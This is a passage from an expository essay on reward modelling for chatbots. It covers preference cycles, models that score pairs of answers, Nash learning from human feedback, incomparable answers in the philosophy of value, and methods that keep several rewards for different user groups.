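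The result depends on how annotators get their rankings. Liu and colleagues first assume that every ranking is equally likely. They then use the more general Luce model, which gives each answer a positive weight. An annotator builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next answer with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must all lie between two fixed limits, so no answer can be overwhelmingly better than another, however long the list becomes.

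Under this model, the probability that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each reward equal to the logarithm of the weight, so the population passes the loop test. The cycles arise because a small panel produces chance majorities among many answers of similar quality. If the list of answers were fixed and their weights all differed, the cycles would disappear as the panel grew. The theorem gives good reason to expect cycles when a few annotators vote on many answers, but it doesn't show that a whole population has circular preferences.

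### How often cycles appear in practice

The clearest measurements of preference cycles come from AI judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models compare pairs of long answers to the same question. Among triples in which the third comparison could complete a cycle, GPT-4o produced one in 4.7%, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. A judge choosing at random would produce one in 50%.

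The order in which the judge read the answers may have caused some of these cycles. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers, accuracy fell by almost 2 percentage points for Gemini and Llama but rose by half a point for GPT-4o, which also had the fewest cycles.

No comparable figure seems to exist for people who judge chatbot answers. The dataset in *LFQA-HP-1M* has 1.3 million human preferences, but many come from the scores of posts on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and scores always give a ranking, which can't contain a cycle. OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers at once, which also rules out a cycle within one person's judgements. Other datasets have only one pair of answers for each prompt, so they can't reveal a cycle.

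Cycles can also arise when criteria, instead of people, rank the options. Gordienko and colleagues searched HELM's results for 23 models in 57 subjects, using sets of three criteria that combined accuracy with measures of efficiency. They found at least one cycle in 51 subjects. But 23 models form 1,771 groups of three, so a typical group may well have none. The cycles are also between entire models, not between answers to a prompt.

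The same study also found many sets of single-peaked rankings, which can't produce cycles. This is the pattern described earlier for people who differ only in their ideal answer length, with models in place of answers and criteria in place of people. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and criteria (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects.

An AI model's circular choices may also come from several orderings that are each consistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 jokes, 50 people in a driving dilemma, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. In the dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

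Chawla and colleagues tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The 80%, 80% and 75% example violates this condition without forming a cycle. All seven models violated it significantly more than would be expected from a single ordering with random errors, even when the prompt wording and order of options stayed fixed.

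Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several orderings, like the three people with different rankings. Each time it answers, it picks one ordering at random and follows it, with some error. Its combined choices can form a cycle even though each ordering is consistent. They found that a mixture of orderings often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. In the driving dilemma, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

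The mixture doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choices were significantly inconsistent even though the best fit had only one ordering. Qwen 2.5 14B needed about 4.5 orderings for half-lives, which have a single correct order, so those orderings can't represent different values. They may be different mistakes or rules of thumb.

### What a richer representation changes

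Whether a reward model encounters a cycle also depends on which answers it can tell apart. A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes the reward from that list. Two answers with the same representation always get the same reward. Dong and colleagues compare the reward model's loss with the lowest possible loss, which a model that knew all the true percentages would have. They prove that the difference splits exactly into two parts:

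extra loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, while the loss in agreement comes from the remaining preferences that no single reward can fit.

In the balanced cycle of medicine answers, a representation that records only whether an answer is quick to read treats the short answer and the referral as identical. One of them beats the long answer two thirds of the time and the other one third, which averages to 50–50. Equal rewards fit that average perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, but merging the two answers causes an embedding loss of 0.057 per comparison. If the representation also records whether an answer is safe for someone with kidney disease, it distinguishes all three answers. The embedding loss falls to zero, but the cycle is now visible and raises the agreement cost to 0.057, so the total loss is unchanged.

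Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the agreement cost. For three answers, it amounts to

average agreement cost ≥ κ · C² / 18

where C is the loop sum and κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs, p being the share who prefer one answer to the other. It applies as long as the reward model's predictions are no more extreme than the data. In the balanced cycle κ is 2/9 and C is 2.08, which gives 0.053, close to the actual cost of 0.057.

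Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues. In all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation grew. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size, and the researchers conclude that the largest representation can be worse than a smaller one.

However, with unlimited data and perfect training, the total loss can't rise when a larger representation keeps every distinction that a smaller one makes, because the reward model can ignore the extra detail. Any rise in the experiments must have another cause, such as incomplete training or a larger representation that lost some of the earlier distinctions. A richer representation does increase the share of the remaining loss that only a different kind of model can remove.

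### Models that score pairs

One such model takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer. It can represent any cycle, but comparing every pair among K answers takes K(K − 1)/2 predictions, or 4,950 for 100 answers. The prediction also tends to depend on which answer comes first.

The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems. It processes each answer once and gives it a vector instead of a single number. With two numbers per answer, A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂), the score of A against B is

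s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and the probability of preferring A is σ(s(A, B)). Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the order doesn't matter. If the second number is always 1, the score becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Larger versions add up several such scores.

The vectors can be drawn as arrows from a common point. A's score against B is the product of the two lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B, so A beats any answer less than 180 degrees ahead of it. Three arrows of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, give every link a score of 0.69, which is ln 2, so the model reproduces the balanced cycle exactly.

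Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from answers rated on honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, and a Bradley–Terry model predicted 50 to 63%. A single reward puts the answers in a ranking, which can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so it could not have scored above 67%. These results show that the new model can learn cycles that researchers put into the data, but they don't show that such cycles are common.

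RewardBench tests whether a model prefers a good answer to a bad one, and its comparisons were not built to form cycles. The average score on it rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. A single reward could in principle get every comparison right, so the gain may come from greater flexibility or easier training rather than from representing cycles.

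The benefit for chatbots is less clear. Zhang and colleagues used their own training method to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot for three rounds with each kind of preference model. With 2-billion-parameter preference models, the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo after the third round was 48.3% with the new kind and 44.2% with Bradley–Terry. But the new kind also led to answers that were 20% longer, and after a correction for length, the win rates were 37.7% with the new kind and 42.2% with Bradley–Terry.

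Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a further weakness. Suppose a fourth medicine answer is clearly better than the other three. Its arrow would have to be less than 180 degrees behind each of theirs, but the arrows of a cycle point all around the circle, so no direction works. Vectors with more dimensions can solve this case, but for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which no vector can represent an answer that beats all its members.

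Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the pair score:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score of A against B

A high enough reward now ranks the fourth answer first, regardless of the cycle among the other three. On artificial data with three answers in a cycle and a fourth preferred to all of them, the hybrid learned faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate.

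The gains on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder test, were small:

| Preference model | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, best version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

At the larger size, a plain reward did as well as the General Preference Model. Huang and colleagues also report that the cyclic part of their trained model didn't meet the condition that would keep it purely cyclic, so it may have learned some of the ordinary ranking too. The hybrid's lead of about one point is therefore weak evidence that real preferences contain cycles.

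### Choosing answers by a game

A preference model that represents a cycle still doesn't show which answer a chatbot should give. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, treats the choice as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. Training looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

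Here P(π over π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. Without a KL penalty, the solution is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other policy beats more than half the time.

In the balanced cycle, let p, q and t be the probabilities of the short answer, the long answer and the referral. The policy's chances of winning are

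- against the short answer: ½ + (t − q)/6
- against the long answer: ½ + (p − t)/6
- against the referral: ½ + (q − p)/6

The three chances always add up to 1.5, so the lowest can't exceed one half. It equals one half only when p = q = t, so the solution is to write each answer a third of the time. A policy that always wrote the short answer would win against the referral only a third of the time.

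Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution is a single answer exactly when one answer beats every other by majority, even if the remaining answers form a cycle. In their example, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The policy always produces the fourth, although nearly half of the people prefer each of the others to it.

If no answer beats all the others, the policy uses at least three answers. Liu and colleagues see this as a way to preserve minority preferences, because a policy that fully maximises a reward tends to settle on one answer. Under their assumptions about random rankings, the probability that one answer beats all the others falls as the number of answers, n, grows. It falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators and almost as fast as 1/n with many.

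However, the probabilities in such a mixture don't follow the answers' popularity. In the uneven cycle, where the majorities were 80%, 60% and 55%, the solution is to write the referral 67% of the time, the short answer 22% and the long answer 11%, even though the short answer has the highest Borda score. The referral gets the largest share because it beats the short answer, which beats the long one by a wide margin.

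Randomised answers also have a drawback for users. Two people who ask the same question about medicines may get different advice, and one person who asks twice may too. Chatbots already vary their wording between replies, but here the recommendation itself would vary. Whichever answer the user gets, two thirds of people in the balanced cycle would prefer some other answer. Randomising gives each group an equal chance of getting its favourite, which may suit a request for a joke better than a question about a medicine dose.

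Training is also more complicated because the opponent changes as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues prove that their training methods converge, but the proofs cover the average of all the policies produced during training, while developers normally release the last one. However, Nash learning offers the best possible worst-case guarantee on average welfare, as the earlier results on distortion showed.

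### Are cycles mostly noise?

The standard approach assumes that conflicting judgements are errors around a shared ranking. If that is true, a reward that ignores cycles is an advantage because it averages out the errors.

Ordinary slips are enough to produce many cycles. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, and picks the better answer of each pair four times out of five, a rate that fits the three-day test described earlier. The three choices form a cycle with probability

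0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%

A study that found cycles in 16% of a person's choices would therefore be no evidence of circular preferences.

Picking a winner between similar answers adds to the problem. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. When the judges scored each answer separately, they gave identical scores to 85 to 93% of the pairs. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases, although a tie was an option.

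In a second test, the researchers rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style. This reversed about 35% of direct comparisons but 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. A judge that reacts to a different feature in each pair can produce a cycle among three equally good answers if one is more assertive, another wordier and the third more flattering. Separate scores can't form a cycle, but two answers with the same score may be impossible to rank against each other rather than equally good.

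The violations that Chawla and colleagues found were too large to be explained by a single ordering with random errors, so some inconsistency is systematic. But a systematic inconsistency may still be a bias that a developer would not want to preserve, such as a judge's preference for flattery.

Nash learning is more sensitive than a reward to errors in close majorities. In the uneven cycle, suppose 49% of annotators, rather than 55%, prefer the referral to the short answer. With 100 annotators, that difference could easily be due to chance. The short answer would then beat both rivals, so the policy would write it 100% of the time instead of 22%, while its Borda score would rise only from 62.5% to 65.5%. A KL penalty would make the jump in the policy's output smaller.

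Asking again helps to separate accidental cycles from lasting ones. If the person with a consistent ranking judges the same three pairs again, a cycle caused by slips will reappear in the same direction only about 11% of the time. For someone whose preferences really are circular and who slips equally often, the cycle will do so about 50% of the time.

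## What if neither of two answers can be ranked above the other?

For some pairs of answers, a careful judge may find that neither is better and yet deny that they are equally good. This differs from a cycle, in which every pair has a winner. A single reward can't represent such a pair, because two numbers are either equal or one of them is larger. Philosophers disagree about whether incomparable pairs exist, but economists have shown how to represent them with a set of utility functions. A chatbot must still send one answer, so the developer needs some rule for choosing.

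Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father has died of a heart attack. He had noticed his father's chest pains a week earlier and done nothing, and he asks whether calling a doctor would have made a difference. The chatbot could answer frankly that early treatment often prevents such deaths, and that many people miss the signs. Or it could answer gently that guilt is common in grief and that hindsight makes signs look clearer than they were, and invite him to talk about his father.

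### What a 50–50 split can hide

If annotators split evenly between these answers, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of zero. At least four situations produce that split:

- Equal value: every annotator finds the answers equally good and picks one at random.
- Ignorance: one answer is better, but the annotators can't tell which without knowing more about the man.
- A divided population: half the annotators firmly prefer the frank answer and half the gentle one.
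- Incomparability: each annotator finds that neither answer is better and that they aren't equal, and picks one because the form requires it.

Three follow-up tests would tell these apart in the ideal case:

| Situation | The same people judge again | They learn more about the man | Someone slightly improves the frank answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Choices vary | Still an even split | Most now choose it |
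| Ignorance | Choices vary | A winner emerges | Little change |
| Divided population | Choices repeat | Still an even split | Little change |
| Incomparability | Choices vary | Still an even split | Little change |

For the last test, suppose 90% of annotators prefer the improved frank answer to the original, and the original splits evenly with the gentle one. The Bradley–Terry model must then predict that 90% prefer the improved version to the gentle answer. If only 55% do, the two original answers probably weren't equal in value. But people also notice differences more easily between nearly identical texts than between very different ones, so this test has to be combined with the other two. A dataset with one forced choice per pair contains none of this information.

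Such pairs can also come from lighthearted requests. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and uses the results to illustrate a question with no clear right answer.

### The small-improvement argument

The case for incomparability usually rests on an argument that the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Applied to the grieving man, it runs as follows:

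1. The frank answer is neither better nor worse than the gentle one.
2. A slightly improved frank answer, with one clumsy sentence corrected, is better than the original frank answer.
3. The improved frank answer is still not better than the gentle one.
4. Therefore the frank and gentle answers are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good answers must also be better than the other. If the frank and gentle answers had been equally good, correcting one sentence in the frank answer would have made it better than the gentle one.

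Let F, F⁺ and G be the frank, improved frank and gentle answers. If a higher reward means a better answer, premise 1 requires r(F) = r(G) and premise 2 requires r(F⁺) > r(F). Together they imply r(F⁺) > r(G), which contradicts premise 3, so no choice of rewards satisfies all three premises.

A developer might try to avoid the contradiction with a margin, counting one answer as better only if its reward is more than 1 higher. Rewards of 0 for F, 1.5 for F⁺ and 0.75 for G then satisfy all the premises. But the margin fails as soon as someone improves the gentle answer too. Suppose G⁺ is better than G, and neither frank version is better or worse than either gentle version. F⁺ must be more than 1 above F, and G⁺ more than 1 above G. Adding these gives

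[r(F⁺) − r(G)] + [r(G⁺) − r(F)] > 2

so at least one of the brackets exceeds 1, and the margin ranks a pair that should have no ranking.

The argument is valid, so critics have to reject a premise. Some reply that one answer is better but we don't know enough to see which. Others hold that the logic of comparative words rules out incomparability, so of any two things, one must be at least as good as the other. Both replies imply that correcting a single sentence could decide which answer is better only if the two were almost exactly equal to begin with, which would be a coincidence. That makes premise 3 easy to accept, but it also means that the judgement in premise 1 may reflect ignorance.

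### Incommensurability, parity or vagueness

Joseph Raz accepts the conclusion. In his example, a person can become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career is better, and even a slightly improved legal career would not be better than the musical one. Raz calls such options incommensurable. He thinks there are good reasons for each, so either choice is justified, and the choice expresses the person's will.

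Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* uses the words more narrowly. Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, and options are incomparable only if no positive relation of value holds between them. Options can be compared without a common unit. Candour and comfort have no common unit, but a clear and honest answer is still better than an empty platitude that comforts hardly anyone. Incomparability in the broad sense that matters for rewards, where neither answer is better and they aren't equal, therefore applies to particular pairs of answers rather than whole criteria.

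Chang believes that many hard cases are not incomparable in her narrow sense, because the options can stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". If we keep making the frank answer slightly worse, it eventually becomes plainly worse than the gentle one, and so comparable with it. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Reversing the changes one at a time therefore keeps the pair comparable, and she concludes that the original frank answer is comparable with the gentle one too, although it is not better, worse or equal. Critics answer that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing them all does.

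John Broome thinks the puzzle is only a matter of vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and in the same way it may be neither true nor false that the frank answer is better. Each of the many ways to make "better" precise gives a complete ranking, and one answer is definitely better only if it ranks higher in all of them.

Broome originally supported this with the "collapsing principle", which says that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A has the advantage and must be better. Chang objects that the principle is plausible only where a common unit measures the value in question. Counterexamples have also weakened it. Suppose a traveller prefers any large country to any that isn't large and otherwise ignores size. Ireland isn't large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France,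 while it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, which would make France definitely large even though it is a borderline case.

Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions but still defends the vagueness view. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues for that view without relying on the principle. Chang's further objection is that we can settle whether a borderline man counts as bald by deciding how to use the word, but if a developer decides to call the frank answer better, that doesn't settle whether it is better for the grieving man.

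### A set of utility functions

The mathematics of incomplete preferences doesn't depend on which philosopher is right. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of utility for people who can't rank every pair of options. He thought that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of standard theory, both as a description of people and as a standard they should meet. In a note with the same title, Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences or if the continuity assumption is strengthened.

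Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the form that most later work uses. Let p and q be lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If preferences meet the standard axioms except completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

where E_p[u] is the average of u under p. One option is better than another if every function rates it at least as high and at least one rates it higher. If the functions disagree about which is higher, the options have no ranking. They are equally good only if every function gives them the same value.

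For the grieving man, suppose each answer has a score from 0 to 10 for candour and another for comfort. Each utility function is a weighted sum, and reasonable weights on candour run from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on comfort. Values change in a straight line between these limits, so checking the two ends is enough:

| Answer | Candour | Comfort | Value with weight 0.4 on candour | Value with weight 0.6 on candour |
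|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Frank, improved | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Gentle | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Frank but kind | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The improved frank answer beats the original at both ends, but neither version can be ranked against the gentle answer. No single reward can reproduce this pattern. With one fixed weight of 0.5, the original frank answer and the gentle answer would both score 5.5, and correcting the sentence would put the frank answer ahead.

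Some answers can still be ranked when the weights are given as a range. The frank answer would not beat the gentle one even if its candour rose to a perfect 10, but it would if its comfort rose from 3 to 5. The answer that is frank but kind beats all the others, including the frank answer, which scores higher on candour. If the weights could range from 0 to 1, it would no longer beat the frank answer. The developer therefore still has to judge the weights, but chooses a range instead of a single value.

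In training, a policy's reward is an average over prompts, which raises a further puzzle. Suppose two people ask the same question in the same circumstances. One policy sends an improved frank answer to the first person and an improved gentle answer to the second. Another sends the original gentle answer to the first and the original frank answer to the second. Neither person gets a better answer from the first policy, because neither kind of answer ranks above the other. But every utility function gives the first policy a higher total, because both policies send one answer of each kind and the first policy's answers are improved. Caspar Hare discusses a gamble with this structure and argues for taking the improvements, but philosophers haven't reached a consensus.

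When a set of utilities leaves two answers unranked, the set may represent a divided population, an undecided person or a developer who knows the preferences only in part. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions decision makers that are really groups of agents, each with its own utility function. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) distinguish people who can't rank two options from people who can, but whose preferences are only partly known to an observer. Only tests like those above can distinguish the three cases.

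### Is a single reward enough for every goal?

Reinforcement learning researchers have argued for years about the limits of using a single number as the reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further by proposing that intelligence itself can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they regarded learning with several objectives as a specialised case.

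Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is instead a special case of a vector of rewards, with only one entry. They repeat the known objection that weighted sums can never select some balanced solutions. They add that no single number can represent lexicographic preferences when scores are continuous, such as ranking answers by safety and using helpfulness only to break ties. A system that learns about each objective separately can also adapt at once if its priorities change, whereas one that has learned only from the total must learn again.

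These are good reasons to keep separate scores, but they don't prove that any answers are incomparable. A lexicographic rule ranks every pair of answers, and ordinary numbers can represent that ranking if the list of answers is finite. Vamplew and colleagues also assume that the system maximises some measure of utility that settles the trade-offs between objectives.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Besides being complete and transitive, the relation must satisfy three axioms:

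- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

They prove that a reward calculated from the latest step alone can represent the goal if and only if all five conditions hold. One of these, temporal γ-indifference, isn't needed if the reward may depend on the whole history. A chatbot's reward model takes the whole prompt and answer as input, so this condition matters less for chatbots than the other four.

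Bowling and colleagues note that completeness allows indifference, as between an apple and a banana, but not the absence of any preference. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must therefore exclude goals with incomparable outcomes, and it recommends being open to other ways of describing goals.

Limits on average harm, like the one in Safe RLHF, violate independence instead. Suppose average harm must not exceed 0. Policy A has a helpfulness of 5 and harm of 0, and policy B has a helpfulness of 10 and harm of 1, so the rule ranks A above B. Now mix each half and half with a policy that has a helpfulness of 0 and harm of −1. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with B ranks higher because its helpfulness is 5 rather than 2.5. No single reward can reproduce both rankings, even if training with some fixed weight on harm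 would produce the same best policy as the limit.

Getting the right behaviour is easier than representing the preferences behind it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that a reward of +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other can express any fixed, deterministic behaviour that depends only on the current state. A developer who has decided that the grieving man should get the gentle answer can therefore write a reward that produces it. If nobody has decided, an incidental difference in reward can determine which answer he gets. Suppose the frank and gentle answers have equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, and correcting one clumsy sentence adds 0.2 to the frank answer's reward. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the odds in favour of the frank answer become e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so almost every grieving user would get the frank answer because of that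 correction.

### Choosing without a ranking

Lambert cites work that separates choosing an option from judging it better. Someone can do the first without the second, which counters the argument that preferences must be complete because people have to choose anyway. The chatbot will send the man something, but its choice need not show which answer its developer ranks higher. Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, which requires an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which requires only that no available option is better. Maximising permits both the improved frank answer and the gentle one, but excludes the original frank answer when the improved one is available.

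Chang rejects maximising. She calls choosing between equally good options "picking", and thinks there is sufficient reason for it. When options are incomparable in her narrow sense, no reasons remain to guide the choice, and a person can only "plump" for one. She thinks maximising seems attractive because we confuse practical reason with narrower systems of rules. The law, for example, permits brushing your teeth any number of times a day because it doesn't cover tooth-brushing, whereas practical reason covers every deliberate act. If the answers are merely on a par, she thinks a justified choice is still possible.

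The money pump is a more worrying argument. Suppose an assistant has drafted the improved frank answer. It may swap that answer for the gentle one, since neither is better, and then swap the gentle one for the original frank answer for the same reason. The assistant has now lost the corrected sentence. If it then paid a small sum to get the improved version back, it would have the same answer it started with and less money. Someone who ranks every pair consistently would never accept such a series of trades.

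Every utility function in the set gives the improved frank answer a higher value than the original. If a function rates the gentle answer at least as high as the improved frank answer, the second swap was a loss under that function. Otherwise, the first swap was. So at least one of the swaps was a mistake under every function, though which one may vary between functions. Broome uses the same reasoning to explain what goes wrong if "better" and "worse" are vague.

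Philosophers have offered several ways to avoid the loss without ranking every pair:

- Some options lose their value if a person keeps switching. A musical career needs years of commitment, so the reasons for starting it also count against leaving it.
- Broome suggested that choosing law over music also means rejecting every worse musical career. A person may later change their mind, but should then disown the first choice.
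- Chang holds that committing to an option can create a new reason to stay with it.

Broome's suggestion translates easily into a rule that software should never accept something worse than an option it has already turned down. An assistant could follow this rule and keep the corrected sentence only if it remembers its earlier drafts. The money pump therefore gives a much stronger reason to remember past choices than to invent a ranking. Chang also questions whether every such loss is a mistake, because the freedom to change direction in life sometimes requires accepting a loss.

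### What training can do

The simplest change is to let annotators decline to choose. An interface could offer two separate options, "equally good" and "can't rank them". If an annotator hesitates between these, it is useful to ask whether fixing one clumsy sentence in one of the answers would make that answer the better one. A yes suggests that the answers were equal.

The training method must then treat equal answers and incomparable ones differently. Counting a tie as half a choice for each answer pulls their rewards together, which is right for equal answers but wrong for incomparable ones. Dropping an incomparable pair avoids recording a false equality, but the reward model still scores both answers from other comparisons and so ranks them anyway. Abstentions also depend on the judge. Annotators may abstain to save effort, and AI judges in the tests by Tripathi and colleagues seldom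 declared a tie even when they could.

Another option is to keep the scores as a vector and discard only answers that are worse on every reasonable weighting. In the worked example, this leaves just the answer that is frank but kind. Looking for such an answer is often more useful than trying to rank the original pair. When several answers remain, the developer needs another way to choose. A cautious developer might choose the answer whose lowest value is highest. Between the improved frank answer and the gentle one, that rule picks the frank one by 5.2 to 5.0. But the rule again reduces each answer to a single number, which brings back the original problem.

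Peter Eckersley (2019) makes a broader case against complete rankings in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He starts from theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. These theorems show that no complete ranking can satisfy several strong moral intuitions together. In one such conflict, described by Derek Parfit, a population of people with excellent lives is repeatedly replaced with a much larger one whose members are slightly worse off. If each step is an improvement, a vast population with lives barely worth living must be better than the first. This conclusion no longer follows if the two populations at some step are incomparable. Eckersley proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions use uncertain objectives, either as partial rankings or as probability distributions over complete ones.

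The proposal doesn't determine what a system should do when a partial ranking leaves its best options incomparable. If the system averages over a probability distribution of utility functions, it is maximising a single number again. One can also avoid the theorems by giving up one of the intuitions. Problems about population size may also have little bearing on most chatbot answers.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that utility functions neglect the possibility that values are incommensurable, and that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. They propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated. For an assistant talking to bereaved people, one standard might be to ask whether the person wants medical facts before giving them. The assistant can then choose an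 answer without treating the gentle one as better, and users can read the rule and object to it.

Standards can also conflict. A duty to answer direct questions honestly favours the frank reply, while a duty not to add to someone's distress favours the gentle one. If negotiators can't rank these duties, they can still agree on a default for the chatbot to follow, but a different default might have been just as reasonable. If developers train the chatbot by scoring how well each answer meets the standard, they also have to decide how much weight to give a small improvement in wording relative to following the default.

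## When is it better to keep more than one reward?

A default answer suits some users and not others. If a chatbot can give different answers to different people, its developer can keep several rewards instead of settling every disagreement in advance. This helps most when people disagree strongly and the chatbot can tell who wants what. But a personal reward needs data about the person, can weaken limits that should hold for everyone, and may favour flattery. Someone also has to decide how to use the rewards.

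### One population, three methods

Suppose 70% of users want short answers to medical questions and 30% want long ones, although their circumstances are the same. A medium answer suits both groups fairly well:

| Answer | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Long | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

If people always choose the answer they value more and all three answers are equally common in the data, the Borda scores are 70% for short, 50% for medium and 30% for long, so a single reward favours the short answer. A max-min rule picks the policy under which the worse-off group does best, which here is always giving the medium answer. No mixture of answers improves on this, because the two groups' values for an answer never add up to more than 1.2. With separate rewards, each group gets its favourite answer.

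| Method | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Max-min | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Separate rewards | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is for a chatbot that always identifies a user's group correctly. If it is right 80% of the time in both groups, each group gets 0.8. Below 70% accuracy, the average is lower than with the single reward. Below 60%, both groups would do better if everyone got the medium answer.

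### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how much a group loses when a developer trains on a single reward. The bound is proportional to both how much the group's preferences differ from other people's and the share of annotators outside the group. With two groups, the difference in preferences is the same for both, so the bound for a 30% group is 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times the bound for a 70% group.

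Their method first fits several rewards, alternating between estimating which group each comparison comes from and refitting each group's reward. It then trains one policy to

maximise over π the minimum over groups u of [average of r_u(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)]

where r_u is the reward of group u.

The max-min rule ignores group size. If only 1% of users wanted long answers, it would still choose the medium answer, and the average value would fall from 0.99 to 0.6. It also compares rewards between groups, although the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary. Adding 0.4 to all three of the smaller group's values changes none of its preferences, but the max-min policy would then give the short answer 40% of the time.

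Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, define a group's distortion as the best welfare that any fixed mixture of answers could give the group, divided by the welfare it gets. This avoids comparing one group's welfare with another's. In the example, the medium answer gives both groups a distortion of 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67, and separate rewards lower it to 1.

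Real groups overlap, which makes this harder. A young coffee expert who works from home belongs to at least three groups, and six groups can produce up to 64 combinations. Training a policy for every combination would leave little data for each. The paper's algorithm, GLHF, keeps one policy per group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the policies for all their groups, and each comparison updates all of those policies. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

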